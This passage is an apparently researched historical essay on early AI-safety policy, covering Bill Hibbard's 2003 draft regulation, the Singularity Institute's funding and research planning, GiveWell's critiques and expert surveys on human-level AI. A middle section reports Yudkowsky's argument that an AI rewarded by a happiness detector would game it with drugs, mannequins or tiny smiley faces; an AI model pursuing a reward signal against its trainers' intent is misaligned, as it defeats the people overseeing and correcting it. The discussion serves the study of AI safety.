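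Hibbard called his plan a first attempt. He wrote that he had no practical experience of politics, regulation, security or law enforcement, and that professionals would have to refine his ideas. He based his argument on the likelihood of unsafe AI without regulation, and did not claim to know exactly how to regulate. He also listed events that could defeat the plan, such as a new technology that made enormous computing power cheap, or Saddam Hussein buying a million PlayStation 2 consoles. Each console performed about 6 billion operations per second, so a million of them would have exceeded the threshold, but the built-in control would not have applied because no single chip came near the speed at which it began.

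### The draft against Kingdon's conditions

The draft specifies who should do what, which is the core of a ready solution. It also partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that no court could verify compliance with a law requiring Friendly AI. An inspector can measure how fast a computer runs and, with access to the code, can probably determine what the program is rewarded for. Brian Atkins, the Institute's co-founder, had earlier asked whether the government would watch every line of every hacker's code. Hibbard's proposal to control the chips made much of that monitoring unnecessary.

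Other technical details were weaker. Hibbard did not explain how a chip would recognise a forbidden cluster. Developers could also avoid a speed limit by running a machine at a tenth of the threshold for ten times as long, which allows the same amount of learning. Later laws that used computing power as a trigger counted the total operations used in training. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. A supercomputer first passed 10^15 operations per second in 2008, and by 2023 a single high-end AI chip could reach about that speed at low precision. An agency could have raised the threshold, but the draft included no procedure for doing so.

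Kingdon's conditions about values and public acceptance would have been harder to meet. The strict version gave the US government a monopoly on powerful AI, and one form of it took fast chips off the open market. Hibbard borrowed the idea of putting a control in every chip from an industry plan for copyright protection that he opposed. He could point out that Americans accepted strict controls on dangerous machines such as automatic weapons, but that comparison persuades only people who already think AI is dangerous. To convince the rest, Hibbard relied on a public movement that did not yet exist.

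Hibbard gave no cost, though a second Manhattan Project would have been expensive. He could have separately proposed a much cheaper part of his scheme, a law requiring anyone with a learning machine above the threshold to report it and let inspectors see it. This would have cost very little in 2003 because no such machine existed.

Hibbard might have found a receptive official in Congress. Members of the mailing list had recently discussed testimony before the House Committee on Science (2003), which was considering a nanotechnology bill. Hibbard mentioned the discussion in his critique and associated the hearing with Brad Sherman, a committee member. But he addressed his draft only to the list.

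### What a happiness detector would reward

Less than two hours after Hibbard posted the draft, Yudkowsky attacked its central requirement. He wrote that a machine rewarded for signs of human happiness could meet its goal with a drug that produced euphoria, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would seem to work until the AI gained the power to replace people.

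Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it what makes people happy in the long run, such as family life, freedom and meaningful work. It would also learn that drug addiction makes them unhappy. He wrote that he took pleasure in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He added that the same objection would apply to any definition of values based on things a machine can observe, and that powerful owners could interpret a vaguer definition, like the Institute's, as they pleased.

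The draft did not mention the long run. Under it, trainers would build a recogniser of happy expressions, and its output would be the machine's only reward. A designer could have followed the wording fully and still built what Yudkowsky feared. Hibbard could have fixed this by adding a clause, and in 2005 he did specify that machines should give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It was harder to determine whether any such clause would work.

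The two men returned to it in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft of his chapter for the Bostrom and Cirkovic volume. Yudkowsky quoted a 2001 article in which Hibbard had proposed the same kind of happiness detector, and asked whether a superintelligent machine built that way would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny drawing from a human face.

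Yudkowsky replied that intelligence would not help, because the AI would use it to pursue whatever the detector rewarded. During training, people correct the detector's mistakes on the examples they can show it. Many rules would sort those examples correctly, but only some match what the trainers mean by happiness. While the AI is weak, it cannot produce the strange objects that would reveal the difference, so nobody corrects the detector. Once it can, the trainers' disapproval matters little to it compared with the vast number of objects it can make that the detector scores as happy. Nothing in the AI's design makes it care about what its trainers wanted, even if it understands what that was.

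Yudkowsky's argument was stronger. Hibbard was right that engineers could train a detector to reject drawings and dolls, but that would fix one error and leave the ones they had not thought of. Hibbard also pointed to a revised design from 2004, in which the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, since a machine that can influence those people can still influence what they agree to.

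Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged a related fault in his design, that an AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot. If Congress had passed his draft in 2003, every powerful learning machine without an exemption would have had to use a design that he later considered unsafe. Yudkowsky had predicted something close to this when he warned that legislators would enforce whichever rule sounded plausible.

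The problem is mostly confined to one clause, however, because the threshold, inspections and licences do not depend on happiness. A law could have required a licence for large learning machines and left regulators to revise the technical standard as research improved, with the burden of proof on the designers, as in Hibbard's looser version. Such a law would still have needed people qualified to judge the evidence, and the few people who had studied the problem were far from agreeing. In the exchange, Yudkowsky remarked that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit the reinforcement design that Hibbard wanted to make compulsory. Hibbard replied that this would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

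### Trust in the public

Some of the opposition came from distrust of Congress and the public, and had little to do with the wording. Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. Samantha Atkins, another list member, thought it foolish to trust the public because, she said, most of them believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard compared this attitude to that of Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to serve humanity and looked down on ordinary people.

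Hibbard had a stronger argument than the comparison, which was that even an ignorant public has a claim to be consulted about a change that would affect everyone, and that people tend to resist changes forced on them. In 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he asked whether the Institute meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce its design except through government. Yudkowsky relied on voluntary adoption, which would not cover the projects that worried Hibbard most.

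### Who took the draft further

Hibbard had sent his critique to two mailing lists, SL4 and one on artificial general intelligence, but he sent the draft only to SL4, where by his own description most members wanted no regulation. He also put a copy on his university web page. No legislator, agency or campaign group appears to have taken it up. Because he circulated the draft so narrowly, its failure to spread is weak evidence about how officials would have received it.

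Hibbard kept arguing for regulation but stopped working on the details. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), which he submitted to an academic symposium on machine ethics, again called for a public movement, regulation and treaties, and added public research money to help regulated projects beat outlaw projects. It left out the numerical threshold and the chip controls. His proposal became less specific, rather than more workable through softening up. He suspected that politicians feared ridicule if they raised a science-fiction subject. For example, he noted that the debate over Social Security, the US public pension system, relied on 75-year projections but never mentioned intelligent machines.

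In his later political proposals, Hibbard asked more of developers than of legislators. He argued in *Open Source AI* that publishing AI designs would discourage corruption and help people find errors. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asked developers to be open about their work because they were acting for all future humans. That book was mostly about the mathematics of safe AI, and one of its eleven chapters was about politics.

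By 2015 Hibbard expected the details of any law to be the main difficulty. In the interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Muehlhauser asked him what could be done about the political problems. Hibbard thought some form of regulation was inevitable once the public understood AI, but expected large numbers of lawyers to make the rules as complex as possible. He compared the 37-page Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which regulated banking, with the 848-page Dodd-Frank bill of 2010. He still thought the largest risks from AI were political, and he considered the Singularity Summits the best thing the Institute had done because they educated the public. MIRI, one of the two affiliations listed in Hibbard's book, published the interview on its website.

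## The case that the research programme was too undefined to fund

Hibbard thought the Singularity Institute was doing the wrong kind of work. Other critics, many of them sympathetic readers of LessWrong, agreed with the Institute that it should do research but could not tell what the research consisted of. If they were right, the Institute had neither a policy nor a research proposal specific enough to fund.

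### Dividing the problem into tasks

In late 2010 the LessWrong contributor multifoliaterose made this argument in a post, "Friendly AI Research and Taskification". Taskifying a problem means dividing it into steps that somebody could start on. Doing so does not guarantee a solution, he wrote, but nobody can make systematic progress without it. He took only limited comfort from the Moon landing and other feats that had once seemed impossible, because people remember the problems that were solved and forget the many that were not.

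He could imagine how research on general AI might proceed. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had described AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs unlimited computing power. Other researchers had programmed rough approximations of it, and clever shortcuts might one day make such a program practical. He saw no comparable starting point for Friendliness. To make an AI recognise human beings as special, for example, a programmer would need to know how the AI represented the world, and nobody had designed that AI yet. The Institute's website listed research areas, including the mathematical formalisation of Friendly AI, but he found them too broad to work from. He said he was willing to change his mind and asked whether anyone had even a tentative list of tasks.

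Several readers tried to define the programme. One suggested using neuroscience to find out what people value and how they reason about morality, applying that reasoning to those values, and then giving the result to an AI as its goal. Another wanted to begin with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Researchers would first work out what information defines a decision problem, then learn how to extract that information from real people, and only then think about building anything. Multifoliaterose accepted that people could study decision theory, but doubted that anyone knew how to carry out the later stages. Without a way to do so, he argued, decision theory had no better claim to support than other basic science. This standard was rather strict, since science funders often pay for the first stage of a project partly to find out whether the later stages are possible.

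A third reader compared the situation with 1939, six years before the bombing of Hiroshima, when, he said, nobody knew how to split an atom. In fact, chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938, and physicists soon knew what they had to measure next, which helps multifoliaterose's argument. But when multifoliaterose read up on the history, he found that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, and he decided to give less weight to expert pessimism. A problem with no visible plan can evidently gain one within a few years.

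One of the Institute's visiting fellows, who came for a few months at a time, also replied, speaking for himself. He said that people there had lists of hundreds of problems and were trying to combine them into a roadmap. He said they had not published the lists, partly to avoid embarrassing the Institute and partly because they had not decided what security precautions made sense. When another reader protested, he explained that the lists were notes from brainstorming sessions, and that nobody knew which problems needed solving or whether the notes phrased them correctly. A former fellow recalled encouraging this sort of work during his stay and mostly being told that everyone should leave Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

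Those lists would have been little help to a donor deciding what to fund, because they had no order of priority and nobody had estimated the cost of working on any item.

### Papers with prices attached

The Institute had offered donors some research projects with set budgets a year earlier. MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009) invited them to choose which grant proposal their money would support. Five sponsors would match donations up to $100,000 until the end of February 2010, and the Institute promised to carry out any project that was fully funded.

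*SIAI Matching Challenge* (Alan, 2009), a post on a blog about reducing suffering, reproduces a $5,960 budget for a paper on anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. Conference fees, flights and a motel came to $1,400, and the remaining $4,560 paid for 1.9 months of a researcher's time at $2,400 a month. The Institute explained that it had added half to its usual 1.25 months for a conference paper because this one had to bring together many different topics.

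This was a fundable proposal, although it covered one paper and left open how anyone would build a Friendly AI. MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) announced that the campaign had reached its target. But most donors did not choose a project. The final tally in the comments on *The Last Days of the Singularity Challenge* (2010) shows that $78,455 of the $100,000 went to the general fund, and donors specifically funded only two papers. One reader put $500 towards a paper on "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in machine intelligence, hoping it would persuade AI researchers to take the possibility seriously. Another thought about paying for a paper but gave his $500 to the general fund because he thought the Institute could better judge where the money should go.

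The Institute also had trouble delivering its papers. Versions of many eventually appeared, but often very late. One was accepted by a conference that was then cancelled, and another, due from an outside author, was never produced. The Institute had underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to finish the work, and its system for reporting progress to donors largely failed. A clearer research plan would not have solved these problems by itself.

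The campaign is some evidence against the critics' view, because donors who could fund a defined piece of research mostly preferred to give without conditions. But these donors already trusted the Institute, and a stranger might have cared much more about what the money would fund.

### GiveWell's interview

GiveWell is an American organisation that evaluates charities and recommends a few of them to donors. In early 2011 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, and others connected to the Institute. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky's $80,000 salary was the highest listed, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month.

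Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more work. The Institute answered, with some qualifications, that "we don't have immediate plans for more funding". Its president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, but this might not be an Institute project. The staff were thinking about better living and working quarters. If the Institute eventually had the right theory and team, a project to build a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky concluded that the Institute was not yet asking GiveWell to recommend it to new donors.

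He agreed that unfriendly AI threatened human survival and that a Friendly AI would be enormously valuable if someone could build it first, but he doubted whether this team and this work would help.

Some LessWrong readers found the answer about funding disappointing. In the discussion under *GiveWell.org interviews SIAI* (2011), one worried that it would be self-fulfilling, since GiveWell might rate the Institute lower for having no plan to expand. A second had given only £10 and said that because the Institute kept its work secret, nobody could tell what a donation achieved. A defender replied that research depends on people and does not expand the way a health programme does, so the Institute needed spare money to hire the right person when they appeared. Another commenter thought this plausible but said the Institute should describe what earlier fellows had accomplished and whom it would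 hire if it could afford to. Such a description would also have been a fundable proposal, and easier to write than a roadmap for Friendly AI.

The Institute's staff later objected that the interview misrepresented it. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the executive director, called Murray's answers problematic and pointed to the strategic plan the Institute had since published. His colleague Louie Helm compared the interview to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, and Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray. Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had also sent corrections before GiveWell published the notes. Murray may well have been the wrong person to ask, but the statement that there were no immediate plans for more money stayed in the notes after Vassar had a chance to correct it.

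### Tallinn's view of the same gap

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped found Skype, was one of the Institute's most prominent donors. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) reported that he and Edwin Evans, another technology entrepreneur, would match donations up to that amount. According to MIRI, donors gave the full $125,000, bringing the total to $250,000.

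In May 2011 Tallinn and Karnofsky spoke by telephone and then by email. Karnofsky was a sceptic and Tallinn a donor, but in the edited transcript they agreed on more than that would suggest (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little of the Institute's research output and considered its main contribution to be pointing out the problem in the first place. He would rather have seen it develop tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that shut an AI down if it behaves unexpectedly. He thought the Institute had enough money for what it was doing, and that the obvious next step was to plan how it would expand the search for answers with more money.

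Around the same time, a participant in one of the Institute's training camps sketched such an expansion. He suggested that a hundred good papers on safety in the right computer science journals might persuade many AI researchers to be careful. He assumed that each paper would take a graduate student a year and cost about $100,000, for a total of $10 million. The figures were guesses, but they show that a large budget could be put to use before a theory of Friendly AI was finished.

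Karnofsky objected that designing safety tools so far ahead was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn granted the point but gave money anyway, because he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He compared himself to a terminally ill patient, for whom doing nothing was worse than working too early. Dario Amodei, a physicist who also took part in the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever researchers eventually built. If he was right, breaking the work into tasks would not have helped much, because the tasks would have addressed the wrong problem.

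### Karnofsky's critique of May 2012

A year later Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute. His post (Karnofsky 2012) is the most detailed outside assessment of the Institute from this period, and only part of it is about the lack of plans.

He saw no clear goals or measures by which the Institute was committing to be judged, apart from very basic ones, such as designing a new website, and very vague ones, such as publishing more papers. He credited it for its new strategic plan and monthly progress reports but thought they did not go far enough. He also found a mismatch between its aims and its activities. The Institute said it wanted to develop a theory of Friendliness, but its staff seemed to spend most of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and Yudkowsky was writing books for a popular audience.

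Karnofsky gave more space to the Institute's arguments, which he thought were wrong. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if someone switched on an all-powerful AI designed to be Friendly, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He preferred what he called "tool" AI, which calculates the action that would best achieve a goal but only displays the result, as Google Maps displays a route without driving the car. An agent also carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, that a powerful tool could help people study safety, and that the Institute was steering researchers towards agents, the more dangerous design. He also thought AI would probably develop in ways that made any theory written in 2012 irrelevant.

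Karnofsky's other objections were about the organisation. The Institute had few impressive endorsements, and its supporters seemed to him to overrate their own rationality. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. He thought withholding money was likely to do more for the Institute's mission than donating.

A costed research plan would have addressed only the first two complaints. Karnofsky wrote that he was unlikely to form a positive view of the Institute's work until it answered his arguments or changed its position. He might even have seen a detailed budget for developing Friendliness theory as a plan for work that would make the world less safe. Open Philanthropy, a funder he later directed, eventually gave MIRI a grant, but his objections in 2012 went well beyond how it documented its plans.

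### Muehlhauser's partial agreement

Muehlhauser read a draft and let Karnofsky print his reaction at the top of the post. He said the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet clearly answered in writing. In the comments, he criticised his predecessors more harshly than Karnofsky had. He wrote that the Institute had gone for years without a donor database, a strategic plan or proper bookkeeping, all standard advice in *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that "money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things." When he became executive director and telephoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had asked for their advice before.

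Muehlhauser (2012) gave his full answer in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He accepted that the Institute's arguments were often vague and that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. On tool AI he relied on a separate reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that tools would have hidden dangers and that designing them safely would take the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. This is a fair objection to relying on tools alone, but Karnofsky had suggested using them to study safety, and Muehlhauser agreed that a Friendly AI team might do so.

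He said the Institute's activities did not yet match its aims because other work had to come first. A serious research team, he argued, would need at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. The Institute had neither, so it had concentrated on building a community that might supply both, through LessWrong, the Singularity Summit and Yudkowsky's popular Harry Potter fan fiction. He agreed that the Institute should test itself against short-term results where it could, but said this was hard when the work concerned events perhaps 30 years away. He also said commercial products would mostly be a distraction.

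This explains why the Institute had produced so little theory. It is less convincing as a reason for having no research plan, since a plan helps attract mathematicians and large donors. Karnofsky wrote in his response that when an organisation has a narrow task, an outsider can compare it with others doing the same thing, set expectations and check the results. If its mission is as broad as reducing the risk from AI by any useful means, a donor has little to go on except the general quality of the people, and so must be much more impressed by them. On this view, the missing plan made the weak credentials a bigger problem, because a well-defined piece of research would have lowered the standard that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had to meet.

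### The secret part of the agenda

Muehlhauser had been trying to get such a document written for more than a year. He suggested it when he arrived as an intern in April 2011, and again in June 2012 in one of a series of priced proposals. In his *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), he wrote that people who had just become convinced that the subject mattered often asked first what the technical research agenda was. The Institute had not explained much of it. Muehlhauser wrote that much of the agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might conceal the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus.

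He thought other parts were safe to share, and gave five problems as examples. Two concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours the shorter ones. The standard version treats the predictor as separate from the world it observes, but a real AI would be a physical object that could damage itself, so researchers needed a version without that separation. The third problem was how to infer what people value from a realistic account of how they make decisions. The fourth was to turn Yudkowsky's 2004 verbal description of how to extrapolate those values into mathematics. The fifth was to use the methods of economics to model how fast a self-improving system might grow.

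Yudkowsky would spend a month describing the problems on LessWrong, and a team of around ten people would then turn his posts into an academic document. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for other researchers and consultants. The list already partly answered multifoliaterose, because a mathematician could start on at least some of its questions. It also immediately drew useful criticism from a reader who doubted that one of the problems was the right one to study and thought existing work had more or less solved another.

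The Institute had a serious reason for secrecy, since it believed that some of the knowledge needed for a Friendly AI would also help someone build an unfriendly one first. Murray had given Karnofsky the same reason for the Institute's caution about patents and commercial products. But the supervirus comparison exaggerates the danger of a list of questions. A DNA sequence is most of what a competent laboratory needs to make the virus, while the Institute was, by its own account, far from knowing how to build any kind of AI. Multifoliaterose had called the secrecy policy "highly dubious" in 2010 for a similar reason. He argued that research on general AI was still very primitive and that work on Friendliness would hardly speed it up.

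Donors can also support research that cannot be published. Governments fund classified work after reviewers with security clearance have examined it, and the Institute could have shown its lists in confidence to a few respected mathematicians who would vouch for them. Without such a review, a newcomer could not tell an agenda too dangerous to publish from one that hardly existed. The visiting fellow's description of quarter-finished brainstorming suggests that, in 2010 at least, the Institute had less to hide than its secrecy implied.

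The document's $40,000 price was about 8 per cent of a year's spending at the level Murray had reported, and roughly a third of what the Institute had lost to theft in 2009, so the Institute could have paid for it in 2011 if it had considered it urgent. Yudkowsky's time was harder to obtain, and in July 2012 Muehlhauser still expected him to begin only in the middle of August.

### The effect on donations

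The Institute's existing income does not seem to have suffered much. *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a study of its tax filings by an unaffiliated LessWrong reader, found that it had taken in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008. Most of the money came from a few people. In 2007, for example, Thiel and two other donors gave a total of $323,000. The reader could not learn from the filings what the Institute would do immediately with more money, but he still decided to give more than he had originally pledged.

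Both matching campaigns also succeeded. In July 2012, one reader gave $3,000 and another gave $1,100 in response to Muehlhauser's defence. Muehlhauser was not sure that such explanations raised money overall. He suspected that many supporters gave out of general goodwill and would find more to disagree with the more an organisation told them.

All this evidence comes from donors. People who looked for a plan, found none and gave elsewhere would mostly have left no record, apart from the occasional comment like the one from the £10 donor. The campaign targets were also modest, so reaching $100,000 is very little evidence of whether anyone would have given $2 million for a good proposal. The Institute had made no such request, and the one outside evaluator to investigate it closely was told that it had no immediate use for more money.

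Vague plans therefore probably lost the Institute little of its existing income, but may have deprived it of the chance to become several times larger. The second loss is harder to establish, because no large donor is on record as having declined only because the Institute lacked a plan, and Karnofsky had other reasons that would have been enough on their own. Even a donor willing to give several million dollars would have found no team to employ in 2011. Muehlhauser's document was a cheap way to start looking for one, since a mathematician who could make progress on a published problem would have been an obvious hire.

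## The case that proposals were not the obstacle

The Institute might have found a mathematician by publishing a list of problems if capable mathematicians and AI researchers had taken the subject seriously, but few did before 2013. Better proposals might therefore have changed little, because the people able to carry them out either saw no pressing problem or did not trust the people describing it. On Kingdon's account, even a good proposal from a trusted source might have taken more than a decade to be accepted.

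### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Horvitz; his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University; Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave Desert in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute was on the list. Horvitz's brief to the panel covered possible policies to constrain the behaviour of autonomous systems, so its members were invited to consider regulation.

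The panel's members talked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar, in California, in February 2009. One group considered the pace of progress and the fear of losing control, a second looked at shorter-term problems, and a third at ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The first group suggested that researchers tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and direct attention to problems they could already act on. The other groups raised several such problems, including malware that learns about its victims and legal liability for an autonomous system's mistakes.

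Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975, during a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, to discuss the safety of this new technique for altering genetic material. The chairs thought their own situation was very different, since AI researchers openly described progress in their field as somewhat disappointing. About five years later, in his slides for the talk *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings had come from outside AI, and the panel's members found them too alarmist.

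A legislator who wanted an expert opinion on Hibbard's draft in 2009 would probably have asked someone on this panel, or one of their colleagues, and been told that the danger was remote. Improving the draft would not have changed that answer.

The panel was more open to research. Its members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, and some wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. The Institute could have proposed either project. Its vagueness may even have contributed to the panel's scepticism, because an undefined danger is hard to assess. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traced a long-term successor project to the questions his panel had raised.

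Selman's comparison with 1975 does not settle whether urgency or solutions mattered more. The biologists' experiments posed an immediate risk that the biologists could reduce with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. AI researchers in 2009 faced no immediate danger and had no obvious precaution to take.

### When experts expected human-level AI

Surveys from the period suggest that many experts thought human-level AI was decades away, but few thought it impossible. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability). Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 forms at a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011. The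 largest survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), received 170 replies from four groups contacted between November 2012 and May 2013.

The table gives the year by which the median respondent saw a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of human-level AI, which each survey defined differently. The AGI-09 figures are for a machine that can pass for a person in conversation. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom asked about one that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

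| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | unknown | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference, 2012 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| General AI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
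| 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These samples favour people who already found the question interesting. Just over two-thirds of the replies to Müller and Bostrom's survey came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them organised or hosted. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check for bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and only three responded. Those three expected human-level AI no later than the average for their groups, but they are too few to show what the rest thought.

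A less self-selected audience had been much more sceptical in 2006. At a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent said more than 50 years away and another 41 per cent said never. The wording was more demanding than in the later surveys, which may account for part of the difference.

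The most-cited authors are the best guide to opinion among established researchers. On average, the 29 who replied gave an 8 per cent probability to an existential catastrophe if human-level AI was developed, and another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance. People at the general AI conferences put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24 per cent. Even 8 per cent is high for a disaster of that size. If these answers are at all representative, the researchers' inaction is better explained by how distant the risk seemed than by disbelief in it.

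Some people outside the field drew the same distinction. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, described the position of Richard Posner, an American judge who had written a book on catastrophes. Posner thought the risk from AI was potentially severe but distant, and recommended only research until the technology was closer or the situation clearer. His view counts against the criticism that the Institute should have had a bill ready for Congress, but it doesn't excuse an unclear research plan, since he wanted research.

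If the obstacle was that advanced AI seemed distant, interest should have grown as AI progressed, whatever advocates published. If it was a lack of proposals, interest should have grown once someone offered a workable plan. Selman's recollection fits the first explanation. He wrote that many AI researchers had changed their minds within about five years, mainly because machines were starting to learn to see and hear, although there was still "no consensus on what should be done". He was only one participant, but as co-chair he was well placed to notice the change in his colleagues.

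### The standing of the messengers

Other critics thought the Institute's main problem was its reputation. Yudkowsky had no degree or academic post, and the Institute had few impressive endorsements. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (August 2010), multifoliaterose, a graduate student in pure mathematics who would later ask for a list of tasks, argued that people who find a speaker unbelievable become less willing to think about the subject at all, even if the speaker is right. He thought that listeners transfer their low opinion of the speaker to the cause, and that others then avoid the subject for fear of being associated with it.

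His evidence came from his own experience in graduate school, where he had met many intelligent people who he wished would take existential risk seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. He blamed some of Yudkowsky's remarks. When asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him, for example, Yudkowsky had said that one colleague would have the task of recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one appeared. Multifoliaterose concluded that donations to the Institute probably did more harm than good, and he advised donors to withhold money until its staff were more careful. He reported that Shulman disagreed and thought the Institute's overall effect on the cause was positive.

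Commenters added more ordinary complaints. One asked what Yudkowsky's qualifications were, and another answered that he had spent a lot of time thinking and writing about the problem and had some influential publications. A third pointed out that people who study epidemics have to get through peer review and win government grants, so their ideas have already survived criticism when they present them to the public. This commenter also thought an organisation worried about AI should be in close touch with computer science departments.

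The Institute's defenders mostly did not worry about the average reader. In the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, one said he would rather have a few very good allies than many lukewarm ones. Another noted that the staff were busy running the Singularity Summit, which was full of researchers working on general AI, the group they most wanted to impress. That was a reasonable way to recruit staff, but it would not have helped much with mainstream researchers like those on the AAAI panel.

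If a lack of standing was the obstacle, the same message should have done better coming from someone respected, and a better document from the Institute should have made little difference. Bill Joy's experience partly supports this. As a well-known chief scientist, he got national attention for a warning with no detailed plan, while few people outside the field's fringes read Yudkowsky's 300 pages. But Joy's warning led to no action on AI, so standing seems to have been enough only to get a hearing.

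The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed, shared many of the Singularity Institute's concerns and was part of Oxford University. According to Shulman, by September 2013 it had the equivalent of 12 full-time staff and a budget of $1.1 million, including the university's overheads. That budget was about twice what the Singularity Institute was spending in early 2011. Academic funders supported Bostrom's group reliably enough to keep it going, but their grants often shifted its work from its core agenda towards their own interests. The comparison is loose, because the Oxford group studied many risks besides AI. Still, it suggests that better credentials would have brought the Singularity Institute more money without making funders much more interested in its central subject.

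In 2014, Multifoliaterose added a note to his post saying that he had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute and had given his concerns too much weight. Standing is also hard to treat as a separate cause, because outsiders in technical fields usually earn a reputation by solving a problem that insiders recognise, and the Institute had published few problems of that kind. A clearer research agenda would have been one of the easier ways to gain the credibility it lacked.

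### How long softening up takes

Kingdon's model gives a further reason to expect little influence by 2013, since it predicts slow progress over a decade for a radical idea, even a well-developed one. In the extracts that the University of Utah reproduces, he wrote that softening up "may be endless". Cairney says that softening up might take decades, and that people who bring evidence to policymakers should expect limited influence in the short term. *Creating Friendly AI* appeared only 12 years before the end of this period.

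Nobody seems to have defended the Institute in these terms at the time, although one commenter on multifoliaterose's post came close. In reply to a complaint that too much depended on Yudkowsky, the commenter said that the subject did not yet have a field and that he expected the problem to be visibly smaller in ten years.

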